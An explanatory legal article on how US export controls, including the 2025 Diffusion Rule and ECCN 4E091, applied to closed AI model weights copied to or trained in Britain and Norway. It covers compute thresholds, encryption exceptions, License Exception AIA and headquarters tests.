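# US export controls on AI model weights stored in the United Kingdom and Norway

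## How US export law reaches a model stored abroad

United States export controls require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad. The main rules for civilian products are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), at 15 CFR parts 730 to 774, which the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and many ordinary commercial products. In January 2025 BIS extended the EAR to the weights of certain advanced AI models through a regulation usually known as the Diffusion Rule, which placed the United Kingdom and Norway among its most trusted destinations. BIS announced the end of that rule in May 2025 and never enforced it, but the text stayed in the regulations until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced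 Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Suppose a US company trains a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day), keeps the weights private, and copies them to a data center in Britain or Norway to serve customers in Europe. In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, BIS accepted that US developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It also saw some risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with robust export controls.

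A model's weights are numbers that decide how heavily each of its mathematical operations counts. Developers first design an architecture, the arrangement of operations that turns an input into an output, and write it as computer code. Before training, the outputs are largely meaningless. During training, the developers feed the model large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. BIS explained that the finished weights are the valuable part. Architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, which may be much easier than training new weights.

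Anyone who has a copy of the weights, the matching code and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. They can also retrain it, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and pass copies on. A customer who queries the model over the internet can do none of this, because they only exchange text with it. The developer can log or filter that text, or close the customer's account.

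### The basic terms of the EAR

An exporter works through the EAR in a fixed order, asking whether the item falls within BIS's jurisdiction, whether BIS regulates the planned movement, where the item sits on the control list, and finally whether the movement needs a licence.

An item within BIS's jurisdiction is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations (section 734.2). This covers every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world (section 734.3(a)). It also covers foreign-made items with more than a set share of controlled US content, generally 25% by value, or 10% for the most heavily sanctioned countries, and some foreign-made items that depend on US technology in other ways. Weights that a company trains in Virginia are therefore subject to the EAR and remain so on a server in Oslo. Being subject to the EAR does not mean that the company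 needs a licence, and BIS warns against confusing the two in section 734.2(a)(3).

The EAR exclude "published" technology and software (sections 734.3(b)(3) and 734.7). Material counts as published once it has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and posting it on an open website is enough. A developer that lets anyone download and share its weights thus takes them out of BIS's jurisdiction, though this is open to dispute if the terms of use limit redistribution. Closed weights remain subject to the EAR. A separate exclusion covers fundamental research (section 734.8), but technology or software from that research becomes subject to the EAR once the company decides to keep it proprietary.

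BIS regulates three kinds of movement:

- An export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner (section 734.13). The term includes the "deemed export", in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.
- A reexport takes place when someone sends an item that is subject to the EAR between two foreign countries (section 734.14). A company that moves its weights from London to Oslo reexports them.
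- An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country (section 734.16), as when the company hands its Norwegian copy to a Norwegian customer.

The Commerce Control List, in supplement no. 1 to part 774, gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit stands for a broad category (4 is computers) and the letter for a type of item (D is software, E is technology). Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are "EAR99" (section 734.3(c)). An exporter can classify its own item or ask BIS to do it under section 748.3 of BIS's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*.

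A licence is BIS's permission for a regulated movement (section 772.1), and exporters apply for one under part 748. A licence exception is a standing permission in part 740 that lets an exporter ship an item without applying for the licence it would otherwise need, provided the shipment meets the exception's conditions. Whether an item needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, recipient and use. EAR99 items seldom need one unless they are going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted recipient or a weapons program.

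### Country Groups and foreign-made items

BIS sorts destinations into Country Groups, which it lists in supplement no. 1 to part 740. Group A is based on membership of international export control arrangements. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021), column A:1 lists every state in the Wassenaar Arrangement except Malta, Russia and Ukraine. The arrangement coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. Columns A:2 and A:4 list members of the arrangements on missile technology and nuclear supplies. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement Participating States* includes both Britain and Norway. Group D covers countries of concern to the US government. Its columns in BIS's *Country Groups* are national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missiles (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). China is in D:5.

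These groups matter a good deal for items made outside the United States. A foreign direct product rule brings certain foreign-made items under the EAR because US technology was used to make them. Section 734.9 contains several such rules, and most have two parts. The first part requires the item to be the direct product of specified technology or software, or to come from a plant that is itself such a product or whose essential equipment is. The second part concerns where the item is going or who will receive it.

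The national security rule in section 734.9(b), a fairly simple example, can cover a foreign-made item that is the direct product of US technology sensitive enough to require a written assurance from the recipient. The item must also be on the control list for national security reasons and be bound for a country in group D:1, E:1 or E:2 (the E groups are the heavily sanctioned countries). The rule would not cover the same item if it were bound for Norway. An item that meets these conditions is subject to the EAR, but the exporter still has to work out whether it needs a licence.

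Our company's weights are of US origin, so BIS can control them abroad without a foreign direct product rule. A model that a Norwegian company trains in Norway is a harder case. No foreign direct product rule named model weights until the Diffusion Rule added one.

### Copying weights, querying a model and renting computing power

An American company can share its AI capacity with people abroad in several ways, and only some of them involve an export.

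Copying the weights from the United States to a British or Norwegian server counts as an export, because the definition covers transmission out of the country. This is true even if the company still owns the file and never intends anyone abroad to examine it. Export Law Blog, a site on US trade controls, similarly concluded that a US company exports controlled technology by storing it on a cloud outside the country.

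The analysis changes if the weights stay on a server in the United States and foreign users query the model from abroad. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (13 November 2014) addressed a similar arrangement. The company that requested it described an online store whose users send data to an application on the provider's server and receive the results, without ever downloading the application. BIS answered that this involves no export of software, so certain foreign governments could use restricted encryption software on a US server without a licence. BIS added that there may still be an export of technology. This could matter for a language model, since an answer containing controlled technical information would itself cross the border.

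The 2014 letter also touched on a case similar to that of the Norwegian server. A provider could send the encryption software abroad to a private recipient, under a licence exception, to set up a storefront there. BIS treated that initial delivery as an export but considered that later use by government customers would involve no reexport of the software. If the same reasoning holds for model weights, the company exports them once, when the copy arrives in Norway, and does not reexport them each time a customer in Sweden or Poland sends a query.

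Renting out computing power is different again, because the customer brings its own programs and data. In an advisory opinion of 13 January, BIS (2009) concluded that providing computational capacity is not subject to the EAR, since the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. There were some limits to this:

- If the provider sends the customer software that is subject to the EAR, it makes an export. Manuals, instructions and technical help that are not publicly available are technology subject to the EAR.
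- Section 744.6 restricts what US persons may do to assist weapons programs, and it applies to services as well as goods. A provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in a country in group D:4, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability.
- The Treasury Department's sanctions, which are separate from the EAR, may also require a licence.

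The provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, and it was not the exporter of any data they took away. BIS reasoned that the user would ordinarily be responsible for such an export because the user gets the main benefit. But an "exporter" under the EAR has to be in the United States, so a foreign user does not qualify. Unless the provider was acting as the foreign user's agent, it seems that nobody was the exporter.

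BIS issued another opinion in January 2011, on cloud computing and deemed exports. Export Law Blog, in *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), thought it settled little more than the first had. The law firm Nixon Peabody, in *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011), objected that the two opinions covered only a few scenarios and left the burden of compliance on users. By the time of the third opinion, DeButts (2014) thought the guidance was complete and that providers of online software now knew how to serve customers abroad without needing export authorization.

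Nixon Peabody's point about users applies to the company with the Norwegian server. That company is in the United States, is a customer of the data center, and decides to send the weights abroad, so the favorable treatment of cloud providers does not cover it.

Under the opinions, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip without a US licence could rent time on the same chip in a third country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this remained the position until November 2026, when BIS placed new limits on large-scale remote access. The opinions had always been a fairly weak basis for the arrangement, because an advisory opinion only gives BIS's interpretation of its own regulations on the facts one applicant supplied. BIS warned in its 2009 letter that different facts might bring different obligations.

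### Encrypted weights

The company might hope to avoid an export altogether by encrypting the weights before they leave. The EAR have an exception for encrypted data, which dates from BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Under section 734.18(a)(5), sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export, reexport or transfer if four conditions hold:

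- The material is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption secures it.
- The encryption meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, or its successors, together with official guidance on matters such as key management. Other means will do if they are at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the material in a country in group D:5.

"End-to-end" here means that the data stays encrypted from the originator (or the originator's security boundary in its own country) to the intended recipient (or the recipient's equivalent boundary). No third party may receive the means of decryption. The originator and recipient can be the same person, so a company can use the exception to send files to itself.

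A backup copy of the weights could meet all of these conditions if the company encrypts the file in the United States, keeps the keys there and stores the encrypted file on rented disks in Norway. The data center's staff may be able to access the file, but under section 734.18(c) access to properly encrypted material is neither a release nor an export.

It is less clear that the exception still applies once the model is running. To answer a query, the processors combine the weights with numbers derived from the user's text. This ordinarily requires decrypting the weights, which puts a usable copy of the model in Norway.

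The company could argue that it needed no authorization. It sent the weights across the border in encrypted form, which the exception covers. Decrypting them needs authorization under section 734.15 when it causes a "release", which generally means that a foreign person inspects technology or source code, or receives it in an exchange. If the company owns the Norwegian servers and only its machines read the weights, it is hard to identify anyone who has received a release.

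However, the exception protects material only while it is "secured using" end-to-end encryption, which weights decrypted in a server's memory are not. Storing them in that state would seem to fall under the ordinary definition of an export. A company that rents its servers would also have to show that their operator never obtains the means of decryption. Under section 734.19, if transferring the weights would need authorization, so would transferring passwords or keys that the company knows will lead to unauthorized release of the weights.

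The exception seems useful for transit and backup copies but a poor basis for running a model. The regulations do not quite settle whether a running copy is an export when a company owns its foreign servers and gives no foreign person access to the keys. A cautious exporter would probably treat it as one.

### The position before January 2025

Before 2025, this made little difference to a company sending weights to Britain or Norway, because it would not normally have needed a licence even for an unencrypted copy. No entry on the Commerce Control List named model weights. BIS described both the control in the Diffusion Rule and ECCN 4E091, the entry it wrote for weights, as new. Until then, a US developer's closed model was subject to the EAR but would ordinarily have been classified as EAR99, unless one of its features fit an entry for something else.

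It was also unclear whether weights were software or technology. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS described AI models as software programs but gave their weights an ECCN with the letter E, which denotes technology. The classification makes little difference for a copy on a foreign server, because sending either software or technology abroad is an export. It matters more inside the United States, where showing technology to a foreign employee is a deemed export but showing them object code (compiled software) is not.

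The company could generally copy its weights to Norway without a licence from BIS. The main exceptions depended on who received the weights and how they would be used. For example, the company would have needed a licence if the recipient was on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that face special restrictions. The limits on helping weapons programs also still applied. Because an ordinary export to a commercial data center needed no licence, there were no licence conditions on how the operator should protect the servers.

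BIS had already imposed controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, to keep certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from developing advanced AI. It extended those controls to more countries in 2023. Exporters needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to China, but the control list still had no entry for the models that developers were training on them.

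## Which model weights the 2025 rule controlled

The Diffusion Rule added ECCN 4E091 to the control list. This entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) or more "operations". Parameters meant any values a model learns in training. The entry did not cover the architecture or the supporting code.

The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), estimated that the threshold was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models of January 2025. By that estimate, the entry covered no model that existed when BIS wrote it.

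### BIS's reasons

BIS argued, based on assessments by US intelligence and homeland security officials, that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It also expected the models to support cyberattacks, mass surveillance and military operations. A hostile government or terrorist group that obtained a model's weights could more easily remove the developer's safeguards. It would also avoid having to train its own model, which takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more.

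Weights are harder to track than chips because a thief can copy the file and send it anywhere instantly. BIS thought that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model's full capabilities, and that further copying would be difficult to stop. It also wanted the weights of each new generation of models to spread gradually, so that governments had time to understand the risks. Under the rule, foreign customers could still query even the most advanced models over the internet.

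BIS did not control smaller models. It acknowledged that some had "concerning capabilities" but thought a control would be ineffective because companies already stored these models around the world and foreign developers offered models of the same class. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with around 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

### Counting training operations

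An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication or one addition. BIS counted operations used in pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to particular tasks. It did not count operations used to collect and curate the data.

The technical notes to the entry illustrate the count with a very simple network. For each piece of data, the network first calculates an output, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations. This makes six operations per parameter for each piece of data. For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words:

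operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Here are two models with invented figures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Operations | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Position | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

The formula holds only if a model uses every parameter to process every token. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and their developers would presumably count only those. If Model B used 100 billion of its parameters for each token, its total would fall to 1.8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold.

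BIS also tried to prevent developers from staying below the threshold by training a small model on text generated by a large one. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model.

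Suppose Model B writes a fifth of Model A's training text, or 4 trillion tokens. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text takes 8 × 10^24 operations. Adding Model A's own training and all of Model B's brings the total to about 2.1 × 10^26, which puts Model A above the threshold although it is no larger than before. If several closed models had supplied the text, the developer would have added the training operations of only the model that had used the most. Each training operation counted only once.

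### Published models and models built on them

Published weights were already outside the EAR, and Note 1 to entry 4E091 confirmed that the entry did not cover them. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. Among these benefits, small research groups use open models to study safety, and small companies have built leading translation tools on them. BIS said it would keep monitoring the risks.

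Companies often download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. Note 1 left such a model uncontrolled unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a figure defined in Note 2, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the control list is the binding text, and its figure is exactly a quarter of the main threshold.

For example, a company might start with an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, when the Note 2 figure is no higher than that. If it adds 2 × 10^25 operations and keeps the resulting model closed, the total exceeds 10^26 but the added operations are within the allowance, so 4E091 does not apply. If it adds 3 × 10^25, 4E091 covers the resulting model.

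Note 2 also excluded from the entry any closed model trained with fewer operations than a threshold based on the most advanced published model. The threshold was the number of operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match that model on a range of widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download.

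The control therefore began at 10^26 operations or at the Note 2 figure, whichever was higher. If someone published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, Model B would no longer need a licence. The note did not require the published model to be American. BIS also specified that the figure should not fall as training methods improved, so in practice the threshold could only rise.

Note 2 bases this exclusion on the number of operations used in training, although the preamble describes it as covering closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open one. BIS itself observed that closed developers' private methods got more capability out of the same computing power. A closed model could therefore outperform every open model and still be excluded if its training used few enough operations.

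An exporter could ask BIS to classify its model, or classify the model itself using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expected that companies would find it difficult to compare a closed model with an open one in this way.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

BIS called training compute, the number of operations used in training, a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of data and compute. It found general agreement that, for a fixed architecture, more compute is associated with better performance. It said it would consider better measures if they became available.

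*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, new architectures and other technical improvements can make a model more capable without more compute. More efficient algorithms can also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A model below the compute threshold might therefore be as dangerous as an older one above it.

BIS warned that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts produce weapons. But 4E091 would not have covered such a model, however dangerous, if its developer had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train it.

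Defenders of compute thresholds reply that such thresholds work best as a first filter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* itself suggests using them to identify models that need further evaluation and oversight. The research group Epoch AI considers compute a useful proxy because it is linked to benchmark performance. Compute is also convenient because, according to BIS, developers of advanced models set a compute budget at the start of training.

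This is a good defense of a threshold that triggers further tests, but a weaker one of 4E091, which gave developers no later chance to show that a model was harmless. A closed model above the threshold needed a licence whatever its safety tests had found. When BIS described how it would review applications, it focused on whether the recipient might divert the weights and could keep them secure.

Another difficulty is that the number of models above any fixed training compute threshold tends to grow. Nobody has a complete count of the models that have passed 10^26 operations since January 2025, because developers do not always disclose their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from details such as model size and hardware, or from benchmark results if the developer has reported nothing. Its list of 33 publicly disclosed models uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

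*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed the higher threshold, 10^26 operations, by the end of 2028, with 148 as the 95th percentile. If Perkins Coie was right about the models of January 2025, none had passed it by then. Epoch AI concluded that regulators who rely on compute thresholds must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Note 2 would have raised it automatically, but only as fast as published models improved.

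### The licence requirement

Under section 742.6(a)(13), a company needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer 4E091 weights to any destination, including the United Kingdom and Norway. BIS imposed this requirement for "regional stability", one of the standard reasons for control in the EAR. A separate anti-terrorism control applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea.

The licence requirement applied worldwide, but License Exception AIA let companies based in the trusted tier make many of their exports without a licence. This tier consisted of the 19 destinations listed in supplement no. 5 to part 740, including the United Kingdom, Norway and the United States.

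The worldwide requirement also did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the trusted tier. This exemption did not mention nationality, so a US developer could let a permanent employee from India work with its weights in California without a licence under this provision. A temporary contractor might not have qualified.

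Law firms disagreed about how BIS would treat the applications it received. The legal blog Trade Compliance Resource Hub reported a presumption of denial for every application. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) described applications as "generally subject to a presumption of denial". ArentFox Schiff and Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* both reported a presumption of approval for the trusted tier.

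The preamble to the 2025 rule is confusing about how BIS would review license applications for controlled model weights. BIS first announced a presumption of denial for "every license application" involving these weights, but on the next page it announced a presumption of approval for destinations in the trusted tier.

The regulation itself is clearer. Its review policy, in section 742.6(b)(14), sets a presumption of denial for end users that are headquartered outside the trusted tier or have an ultimate parent headquartered outside it. This text comes from *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Perkins Coie described the policy in much the same way.

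Recipients based in the trusted tier did not face a presumption of denial. Section 742.6(b)(14) contained no presumption of approval either. BIS wrote one into the parallel paragraph on chips, but for weights it appears only in the preamble. An applicant could reasonably have expected approval, but the regulation did not guarantee it.

The section also depended on where the recipient was based, whereas the second statement in the preamble was about where the weights were going. This could affect an application to send weights to Norway:

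- If the recipient was a Norwegian company with no foreign parent, or the Norwegian branch of a US company, there was no presumption of denial.
- If it was the Norwegian subsidiary of an Indian company, BIS would presume denial, even though the weights were going to a trusted destination.

### A model trained in Norway

BIS worried that weights produced abroad with US technology would carry the same risks as those produced in the United States. It therefore added a foreign direct product rule for weights, in section 734.9(l).

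Take an invented Norwegian company that trains a closed model in Norway with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. This comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The company has no US owners or staff, but it uses advanced chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. Its weights would have come under the EAR as follows:

1. The weights meet the description in 4E091, and none of the exclusions applies.
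2. The chips are themselves subject to the EAR. Another foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9(h), covers advanced chips made abroad with certain US technology or software. The Diffusion Rule extended it to chips bound for any country.
3. The chips count as a "major component" of the plant that produced the weights. BIS explained in the preamble that it would treat chips and servers in this way, so the data center is in effect a factory whose product is the model.
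4. The destination does not matter, because section 734.9(l) applied to weights going anywhere in the world.

The company could still run the model on its own servers in Norway without a licence, because that involves no reexport or transfer. Copying the weights to a data center in Sweden would be a reexport and would require a licence or an exception. To sell a copy to an Indian company, it would have to apply to BIS for a licence and would face a presumption of denial. The United States could therefore have blocked a sale between two foreign companies, even though neither had trained the model in the United States.

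The model's weights would have remained subject to the EAR even if the company later fine-tuned them or quantized them (reduced their precision to save memory) on chips outside BIS's jurisdiction. The company could have avoided the rule by using only such chips from the start, but BIS had found that many foreign developers relied on chips made with US technology.

Section 734.9(l) refers readers to the review policy for chips in section 742.6(b)(10), probably because of a small drafting error. According to the preamble, foreign-made weights would have the same review policy as other 4E091 items, which points to section 742.6(b)(14).

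### Red Flag 28

The rule also addressed companies that rent out computing power for training. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that should lead a business to ask more questions before a transaction. Red Flag 28, in supplement no. 3 to part 732, concerned providers that helped train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the trusted tier.

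BIS was mainly thinking of a US cloud provider whose customer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. Suppose an Indian company's American subsidiary rents chips in Virginia and trains a controlled model on them. The finished weights are still in the United States when the provider hands them over, but the subsidiary might then send them to its parent in India without a licence. If it did, the provider might have aided and abetted the violation.

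BIS told providers to ask such customers whether they intended to export the model. If a customer did, the provider should apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer that it must do so.

This did not overturn BIS's 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not itself an export. The provider's potential liability came from the customer's later export of the weights. Even so, ArentFox Schiff thought that Red Flag 28 could become a "vast expansion" of the EAR into training services within the United States, depending on how the incoming Trump administration treated it. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Designed to Protect American* (2025) was more measured, advising that handing over the weights within the United States could create liability in some circumstances and, at a minimum, required the provider to ask where they were going.

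The red flag was worded more broadly than BIS's example, since it did not require the customer to be in the United States. A provider would have had to make the same inquiries if a Norwegian company with an Indian parent wanted to train a controlled model. A customer whose headquarters and ultimate parent were both in Norway or Britain would not have raised the flag.

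## What the trusted tier allowed in Britain and Norway

A US developer needed License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization), in section 740.27, to keep a controlled model in Britain or Norway without a licence. The exception depended on the 19 trusted destinations listed in paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740. Besides the United States, Britain and Norway, these were Canada, five destinations in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Denmark and Finland).

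BIS gave two criteria for the list. Each destination's government had to have taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the destination had to have an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. When BIS repeated the criteria in its discussion of weights, it referred to significant economic benefits instead of these shared interests. BIS published no findings on individual countries, so readers cannot tell from the rule how Norway and Britain qualified or how close other countries came.

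### The middle group and the arms-embargoed group

Law firms often call the trusted destinations Tier 1. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China. BIS kept its strict chip rules for Tier 3 and reviewed any licence application with a presumption of denial. It capped the supply of advanced chips to every other country, and these countries formed the middle group.

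BIS expressed the caps in total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, which can be added up across a data center. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 was powerful enough to fall under the strictest chip control. A buyer in the middle group could obtain chips in three main ways:

- A small buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a separate licence exception, which is about 5,600 chips of 4,800 TPP each.
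- For larger orders, BIS would presume approval of licences until the country reached 790 million TPP, or about 165,000 such chips, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. After that it would deny applications.
- A data center company that passed a security review could become a National Validated End User, with its own allowance in each country where BIS authorized it. The allowance started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to about 5.1 billion in 2027. BIS aimed to keep these companies about a year behind the largest clusters used for training.

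A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100% by giving the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips. BIS would then add the country to paragraph (b) of the supplement. Paragraph (b) was still empty in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulation checked in July 2025. The rule offered no similar procedure for joining the trusted tier.

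Weights had no such allowance, since the presumption of denial for companies based in the middle group began with the first copy.

### License Exception AIA, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (a) of section 740.27 authorized exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced chips, with related software and technology, to companies located in the trusted tier. Its headquarters test excluded any company, even one located in Norway, if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the tier.

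Paragraph (a)(1) lists the eligible hardware, mainly the most advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. BIS narrowed this list a day after publishing the Diffusion Rule, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The amended text covers the main category of chips only if they come from an "approved or authorized" designer, and it was still in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in August 2026. Paragraph (a)(2) adds software and technology for the hardware, and then 4E091 weights, subject to the requirements of paragraph (a)(3).

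Paragraph (a)(3), the separate authorization for weights, let exporters send them to companies based in the trusted tier, even if the company would receive them elsewhere, unless that place was Macau or a D:5 country. The facility storing the weights had to meet the security conditions in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748, but it did not need to belong to a validated end user.

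Those conditions may not have been meant to apply inside the trusted tier. BIS said they were meant to protect models in destinations with "heightened risks of diversion", a description that does not fit Norway well. In one passage of the preamble, BIS wrote that AIA authorized exports of weights to companies located in the trusted tier and "also" to trusted companies elsewhere, which suggests that these were separate permissions and that only the second carried conditions.

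The general authorization in paragraph (a) covers chips and their software but not model weights. Weights qualify only through paragraph (a)(3), which makes no exception for facilities in trusted countries. BIS also told exporters in the preamble that they could not use AIA for weights unless the end user had the security measures in place, and Perkins Coie likewise treated secure storage as a general condition. A server in Norway would therefore have had to meet the security conditions, though BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply.

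Paragraph (b) deals with paperwork. The exporter of chips had to tell the "ultimate consignee" how BIS classified them. For AIA, the ultimate consignee is the company that owns the items, which may not be the company that runs the building. This owner then signed a one-time certification, agreeing not to do any of the following without BIS's permission:

- send the chips to a use or user that part 744 prohibits, such as a weapons program;
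- rent them out for training 4E091 models to a company that is located or based outside the trusted tier, or has its ultimate parent there;
- pass the chips themselves on to such a company.

The exporter also had to notify the owner in writing with each shipment. Under paragraph (c), the exporter had to send BIS the certification before the first export if the owner was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 53,000 chips of 4,800 TPP each. Paragraph (a) has no such threshold and, read alone, would have required exporters to submit every certification.

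The certification and the report to BIS applied only to chips. A developer could have copied its weights to Norway under AIA without telling BIS, although it would have had to keep records of using the exception. For weights, BIS focused mostly on how the recipient stored them.

| | Advanced chips | 4E091 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted locations under AIA | Trusted tier | Anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries |
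| Headquarters of recipient and ultimate parent | Trusted tier | Trusted tier |
| Certification by the owner | Required once | Not required |
| Certification sent to BIS | For large cumulative orders | Not required |
| Security conditions on the facility | None under AIA | Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 |
| Licence policy for a middle-group company in its own country | Presumption of approval up to a cap | Presumption of denial |

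BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that companies could use the new licence exceptions as soon as the agency published the rule. They did not have to comply with the licence requirements until 15 May 2025, so developers did not need licence exception AIA for the first four months.

### The headquarters test in five cases

These cases assume that BIS had enforced the rule and that the model's weights fell under 4E091.

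Under AIA, a US lab could store its own weights in Norway without a licence for each new version of the model, provided the facility met the storage conditions. The lab qualified because it owned the weights throughout, which made it both exporter and recipient, and its headquarters were in the United States, which is on the list.

**The same lab uses a British-owned data center.** AIA applied here too, whether the building was in Britain or Norway. The lab still owned the weights, and even if the British operator's access made it a recipient, it was also based in the trusted tier. Because the lab no longer controlled the building, it would have needed the operator's cooperation to meet the storage conditions, presumably through their contract.

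Suppose a tenant in London is the subsidiary of a company from India, a middle-group country, and wants its own copy of the weights. AIA did not apply, though the regulation's wording was unclear. Paragraph (a)(3) covers companies "headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered," in the trusted tier. A subsidiary with its head office in London seems to satisfy the first half of that phrase, whoever owns it.

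BIS rejected this interpretation in the preamble, stating that exporters cannot use AIA to send weights to a company whose ultimate parent is outside the tier. The licensing policy also presumes denial for these companies, so the lab would probably not have obtained a licence either.

The tenant could still query the model over the internet, or rent chips from a British owner for any lawful purpose other than training a 4E091 model. To own chips in London, it could use the exception for small orders or apply for a licence. BIS's policy for such an application is ambiguous, because one paragraph sets a presumption of approval, without a cap, for chips going to a trusted destination, while another applies the country caps to companies with a parent in the middle group.

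AIA did not apply to chips or weights for a company running a site in Norway if its ultimate parent was Chinese. The literal reading of paragraph (a)(3) is also hard to accept here, because it would have let a Chinese group obtain controlled weights without a licence by setting up a subsidiary with a head office in Oslo, even though that subsidiary could not have received any advanced chips under AIA. BIS would have reviewed licence applications for either the chips or the weights under a presumption of denial.

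BIS introduced the chip restriction in 2023, before the Diffusion Rule. It covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operate. The end of the Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether the restriction still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that it did.

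The outcome is less clear if the Chinese-owned company were only the landlord and a US lab kept its weights on its own servers in the building. The lab, as owner of the weights, would still have passed the headquarters test. Paragraph 13 of Supplement no. 10 covers ownership from China and other D:5 countries, but the AIA exception did not make that paragraph a condition of storage, so it did not expressly rule out such a landlord. However, if the landlord could obtain a usable copy of the weights, the lab would arguably have been transferring them to a company that failed the test.

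Sending weights from Britain to a middle-group country was a reexport, and whether AIA applied depended on who received them. If a US lab moved a copy from London to a server it ran in India, AIA applied as long as the Indian facility met the storage conditions. If the lab sent the copy to an Indian company, AIA did not apply, and BIS would review a license application with a presumption of denial.

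The same lab could not have used AIA to move chips from London to its own site in India, because the exception covered chips only within the trusted tier. BIS was in this respect more permissive with weights than with chips, even though it considered weights easier to copy and divert. It may have wanted to let US developers serve customers around the world while keeping the largest training clusters in trusted countries.

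### Limits on Universal Validated End Users

A large cloud company based in the trusted tier could apply to become a Universal Validated End User (UVEU) if it wanted to put chips in India as well as Norway. This status gave it a single authorization to equip data centers anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries, and its chips did not count against the national caps. In return, it had to follow all of supplement no. 10, give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data center, and stay within limits on where it placed its computing power.

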